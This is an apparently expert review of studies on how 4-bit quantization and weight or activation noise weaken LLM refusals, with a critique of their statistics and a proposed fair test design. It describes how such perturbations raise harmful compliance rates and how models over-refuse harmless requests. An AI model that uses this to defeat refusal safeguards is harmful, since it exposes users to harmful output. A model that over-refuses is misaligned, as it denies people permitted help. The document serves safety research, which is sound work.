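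The number of prompts isn't stated, but almost all the rates for quantized models are multiples of 1/300, which suggests 300 prompts. If so, the model fulfilled 12 more requests with level 1 noise and 31 more with 4-bit rounding. Noise at level 0.6, which does as much damage to general language ability as rounding, would presumably add fewer than 12. Rounding therefore seems to have weakened this model's refusals at least two and a half times as much as that noise would.

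The 10.3-point increase caused by rounding is unlikely to be chance, since its standard error is about 3 points even if the pairing of prompts is ignored. The 6.3-point gap between rounding and level 1 noise is less certain, with a similar standard error. The weight-noise rates are also all multiples of 1/300, which suggests a single noise draw per level, and Kaya's experiments showed that individual draws can differ by several points. The paper describes its quantizers only by bit width, so the result may not apply to every 4-bit format.

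### How much ordinary refusal training helped

Most of the improvement after quantization came from the 100 ordinary gradient steps. The table gives HarmBench attack success rates in percent for Llama. In the last column, the zeroth-order steps changed only the four layers the researchers scored as most sensitive.

| Disturbance | Before training | After 100 gradient steps | Plus 10 zeroth-order steps, all layers | Plus 10 zeroth-order steps, four layers |
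|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| W4A16 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| W4A4 | 25.7 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Activation noise, 8% | 20.3 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Activation noise, 10% | 25.7 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 19.9 |

Under W4A16, the rate of fulfilled requests fell by 14.3 percentage points for the version refined in all layers, and ordinary training accounted for 12 of those points. Ordinary training also reduced the damage from rounding. Before training, the 4-bit copy's rate was 10.3 points higher than the original's. After 100 gradient steps, it was 2.3 points higher.

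According to the margin model, gradient training on refusals keeps widening the refusal margin even after the model has learned to refuse, and a wider margin lets refusal survive larger disturbances to the weights. A developer can therefore get much of the protection that weight noise is meant to provide just by training on refusals for longer. Noise is worth using only if it protects refusal better than this extra training does.

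The extra training reduced Llama's general performance. Its perplexity rose from 8.28 to 9.41, a larger increase than 4-bit rounding had caused in the untreated model, and its average accuracy on eleven ordinary tasks fell from 67.8% to 66.5%. The protection was also uneven. Llama Guard's rate under level 2 weight noise fell from 22.3% to 10.7%, but under the strongest activation noise it fell only from 62.7% to 59.2%.

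### Whether the zeroth-order steps added anything

Refining all layers reduced the number of requests that the 4-bit copy fulfilled from 27 to 20, probably out of 300. This drop could easily be chance, but testing that requires knowing how many replies changed in each direction, which the paper does not report. If no request went from refused to fulfilled, the drop would be statistically significant (p = 0.016). If one did, the p-value would be 0.04, and if two did, 0.065. In Kaya's experiments, even 8-bit rounding changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts, which would be 9 to 30 requests here.

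The phrase search recorded a bigger drop, from 41 requests to 25. The choice of prompts is a less likely explanation for a change of that size. But the refined model was only one of several that the researchers quantized, and the others did not show the same benefit. They also tried the zeroth-order steps on layers chosen by the importance measures SNIP and WANDA. These are the rates in percent after W4A16 quantization:

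| Layers changed by the zeroth-order steps | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 gradient steps only) | 9.0 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| All layers | 6.7 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| 12, 24, 29 and 31 (most sensitive) | 9.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| 13 to 16 (SNIP) | 11.3 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| 28 to 31 (WANDA) | 13.7 | 12.0 | 16.0 |

Before quantization, all of these models were nearly identical, with HarmBench rates of 6.7% or 7.0% and perplexities between 9.407 and 9.423. After quantization, the four refined models had HarmBench rates between 6.7% and 13.7%. Their average of 10.2% was slightly worse than without refinement.

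The paper takes this spread as evidence that the choice of layers matters, but rounding could also produce it by chance. A tiny change can make a weight near the midpoint between two stored values round the other way, so two almost identical models can have somewhat different rounding errors and differ in their borderline refusals. Telling these explanations apart would require repeated runs for each choice of layers. Either way, a gain of 2.3 points is small compared with the differences among the refined models.

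Weight noise is a more direct test, because the zeroth-order steps are meant to lower the loss under such noise. Refining all layers had almost no effect. At level 2, perplexity moved from 21.7101 to 21.7099, and all three attack success rates stayed the same. At level 3, the HarmBench rate fell from 11.3% to 11.0%, a difference of one request. If smoothing had made refusal less sensitive to changes in the weights, the benefit should have appeared here as well as under W4A16.

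The layer-selected versions improved slightly under level 2 weight noise, from 12.0% to 10.7%. The improvement and the perplexity (21.53) were the same whether the researchers changed the most sensitive layers, the SNIP layers or the WANDA layers, so the improvement probably came from something these runs shared rather than from the choice of layers. One possible cause is the file format, since the paper's settings specify bfloat16 checkpoints only for the layer-selected refinement.

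The small effect of ten zeroth-order steps is unsurprising, because with eight samples per update they explored at most 80 random directions in a space of 8 billion dimensions. The perturbation scales listed in the paper run from 0.0001 to 0.003, and four of the five are below the 0.0018 that matched 4-bit rounding in the 64-weight example. Both limits make the experiment a weak test of the smoothed loss. Backpropagation through noisy weights gives a much more precise gradient and might have a larger effect in the same number of steps.

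As a control, the researchers compared 100 gradient steps plus ten zeroth-order steps with 110 gradient steps, which matched the number of updates. They report that the version with zeroth-order steps had a lower average rate across the three judges under every disturbance, but they show the comparison only in a chart. This result makes it less likely that extra training alone explains the gain. It doesn't rule out luck in the rounding, because each version again appears to be a single training run.

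The choice of hyperparameters may also have improved the reported results. The settings include four learning rates and five perturbation scales for refining all layers, which allow 20 combinations, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the one they report. If they chose it by its performance on the quantized models, the best of 20 would look better than a typical run even if the method had no effect.

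The refinement adds only about 13% to training time, but its peak memory is slightly more than one of the 24 GB graphics cards used for Llama can hold.

### Qwen2-7B and the limits of automatic judges

Before extra training, Qwen2-7B's HarmBench attack success rate was 29.7% at full precision and 27.7% with 4-bit weights, so rounding did not weaken refusal in this test. The 100 gradient steps lowered the full-precision rate to 11.0% and the 4-bit rate to 8.7%. Refining all layers then lowered the 4-bit rate to 7.7%, which is a drop from 26 successful attacks to 23 if we again assume 300 requests. With level 2 weight noise, the rate fell from 11.6% to 11.1%.

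The weight-noise levels for Qwen are inconsistent within the paper. Level 2 noise raises the trained model's perplexity to 22.5 in one set of results, but raises the perplexity of almost identical models only to 12.4 in another. The level numbers therefore can't be used to choose a noise scale, even relative to each other.

Under W4A4, Qwen stopped producing usable text. Its perplexity was 3,232 before the extra training, and the judges gave conflicting results on its replies. HarmBench's classifier counted none of them as harmful, Llama Guard counted 72.3%, and the phrase search counted all of them, because meaningless text contains no refusal. After the gradient and zeroth-order stages, Llama Guard's rate fell from 86.7% to 79.3%. The paper marks this as an improvement, but perplexity was still 2,887, so the drop has nothing to do with refusal. A test of quantized models needs a separate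 category for incoherent replies, as Kaya's judge had.

### Activation noise in finished models

*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* measures refusal in a wider range of models, but doesn't quantize them or train them to resist noise. Its researchers added fresh Gaussian noise to the activations in every layer on each forward pass. They used harmful requests that models normally refuse and had Llama Guard 2 classify the replies. Harmful output rose in most of the models, by as much as 27%.

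The size of the effect varied widely between models. The model least affected, relative to the variation between trials, had a harmful rate of 30.0% without noise, 27.5% at the lowest noise scale and 35.2% at a scale of 0.009. Larger models weren't consistently more robust. Gemma 7B withstood noise less well than Gemma 2B, while the newer Gemma-2 27B did much better.

The reported p-values, all below 0.001 for the affected models, are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers searched for noise levels at which the score differed significantly from the baseline and the text remained readable, so they partly selected for significant results. The 12 trials at each level also reused the same prompts with different noise, so they show that the effect recurs across noise draws but not how much it would vary with other prompts.

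Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. As the noise increased, it went from coherent refusals straight to empty or incoherent replies, and the researchers found no noise level at which it wrote readable harmful answers. They suggest that online reinforcement learning after pretraining had built refusal more deeply into the model. That is plausible, but Qwen2.5 differs from the older Qwen2 in other ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Resistance to activation noise also doesn't guarantee resistance to rounding. Kaya found that the smaller Qwen2.5-3B was more likely to continue harmful replies after 4-bit quantization.

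The paper also states that deeper safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection. It bases this claim on an experiment that trained Gemma 2B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with different numbers of examples and passes through the data. Under strong noise, the resulting versions scored similarly, but the experiment measured mathematical ability, not refusal. *Aligned but Fragile* found that further training on refusals did reduce harmful replies under both noise and 4-bit rounding, although it helped less against activation noise.

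### Refusing harmless requests

A model's attack success rate can fall because it recognises harmful requests better or because it refuses more of everything. *Aligned but Fragile* reports perplexity and accuracy on ordinary tasks, but those tasks rarely prompt a refusal. The drop in attack success rate from 21.0% to 9.0% under W4A16 could therefore be partly due to over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the model should answer.

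Noise training particularly risks making the model refuse harmless requests, because it rewards wider margins. Suppose harmful requests have refusal margins of 2, borderline harmless requests have margins of −2, and quantization shifts each margin by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quantized model then makes the wrong choice on 2.3% of each group. If training simply adds 1 to every margin, the error rate on harmful requests falls to 0.13%, but the quantized model now refuses 15.9% of the borderline harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would show the large improvement but miss the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

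*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* cites earlier research in which 300 to 500 carefully chosen safety examples improved refusal without making the model less useful, while larger sets caused over-refusal. The Llama and Qwen experiments used the 800 examples in CB-Safety, which is above that range, but the right number probably depends on the data and the model.

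If the noisy batches included borderline harmless requests, the noise would penalise a narrow margin on either side of the boundary between answering and refusing, instead of only pushing that boundary towards refusal. For example, the model should explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer but refuse to help someone poison a colleague.

### A fair test

A fair test would compare training methods that start from the same model and use the same examples in the same order for the same number of steps. Six versions would cover the main comparisons.

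| Version | Gradients per step | What it controls for or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1 | The effect of extra safety training |
| Ordinary training with twice the batch size | 2 | The effect of extra computation |
| Weight noise at half the 4-bit noise scale | 1 | Whether mild noise is enough |
| Weight noise at the 4-bit noise scale | 1 | The step-size rule |
| Weight noise at twice the 4-bit noise scale | 1 | Protection against coarser or structured errors |
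| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 2 | Whether a worst-case direction works better than random noise |

The SAM version needs its own search for a suitable radius, because the choice of radius mattered a great deal in Fan and colleagues' unlearning experiments. The researchers should tune every method with the same number of trials and choose the settings on prompts that aren't in the final test.

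They should then quantize each trained model with round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ and Q4_K_M, which would cover common 4-bit methods. A 3-bit format would test a larger error, and an 8-bit copy would show how much labels change when rounding has little effect. At least one 4-bit method should play no part in choosing the noise scale, to test whether the noise also helps with quantizers it wasn't tuned for, since other people will choose their own formats.

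The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, forced starts and borderline harmless requests. Plain harmful requests may not be enough alone, because the model may refuse them by too wide a margin for rounding to change the outcome. The researchers should count refusals of the harmless requests before and after quantization. If models trained with two methods refuse harmless requests at different rates, the researchers can adjust the share of harmless training examples until the rates match, and then compare attack success.

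Comparing only the quantized models would mix two benefits, since a method might lower attack success in general without improving resistance to rounding. The researchers should therefore also compare the changes caused by quantization:

$$D = (q_{\text{noise}} - u_{\text{noise}}) - (q_{\text{ordinary}} - u_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

where $q$ is the attack success rate after quantization and $u$ is the rate before it. A negative $D$ means that quantization increased attack success less in the noise-trained model. For instance, if the rate rises from 7% to 9% after ordinary training and from 7% to 8% after noise training, $D$ is −1 point. The developer will still care most about the final rates, because a model with a stable but high attack success rate isn't safe.

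### How many prompts and training runs

Because the original and quantized models answer the same prompts, the analysis can use paired statistics. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the quantized model complies, $c$ the number on which only the original complies, and $n$ the total. The estimated shift is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

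The fraction $(b+c)/n$ is the churn. With 562 prompts and 18% churn, as in Kaya's forced-start tests, the standard error of the shift is about $\sqrt{0.18/562} = 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate, so even a single model's shift must be larger than that to be distinguishable from zero at that level.

Comparing two training methods is harder because $D$ is the difference between two uncertain shifts. If the label changes in the two models are independent, the standard error of $D$ is about 2.5 points with 562 prompts. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require around 1,100 prompts. Detecting a 2.3-point difference, the size of the gain in *Aligned but Fragile* under W4A16, would require more than 5,000. If the changes are correlated between the two models, fewer prompts would be needed.

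Adding prompts doesn't remove the variation between training runs. The four refined Llama models had a standard deviation of about 3 points after 4-bit quantization. This is only a rough guide to the variation between runs, because some of the spread would disappear with more prompts and the models differed in which layers were changed. If runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging three runs per method would leave a standard error of about 2.4 points on the difference between methods, and averaging ten would reduce it to 1.3.

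At the speed reported for Llama's gradient stage, 100 steps take about 19 minutes, so ten runs of all six versions would take only roughly 25 hours on similar hardware. This assumes that steps with two gradients take twice as long, and it doesn't count the search for good settings. Evaluation would take more work, since 60 trained models with six quantized copies each make 420 models to test. The researchers could measure refusal margins on all of them with short forward passes, which would also detect changes too small to flip a label. They could then generate and judge full replies for the same random subset of runs for every training method.
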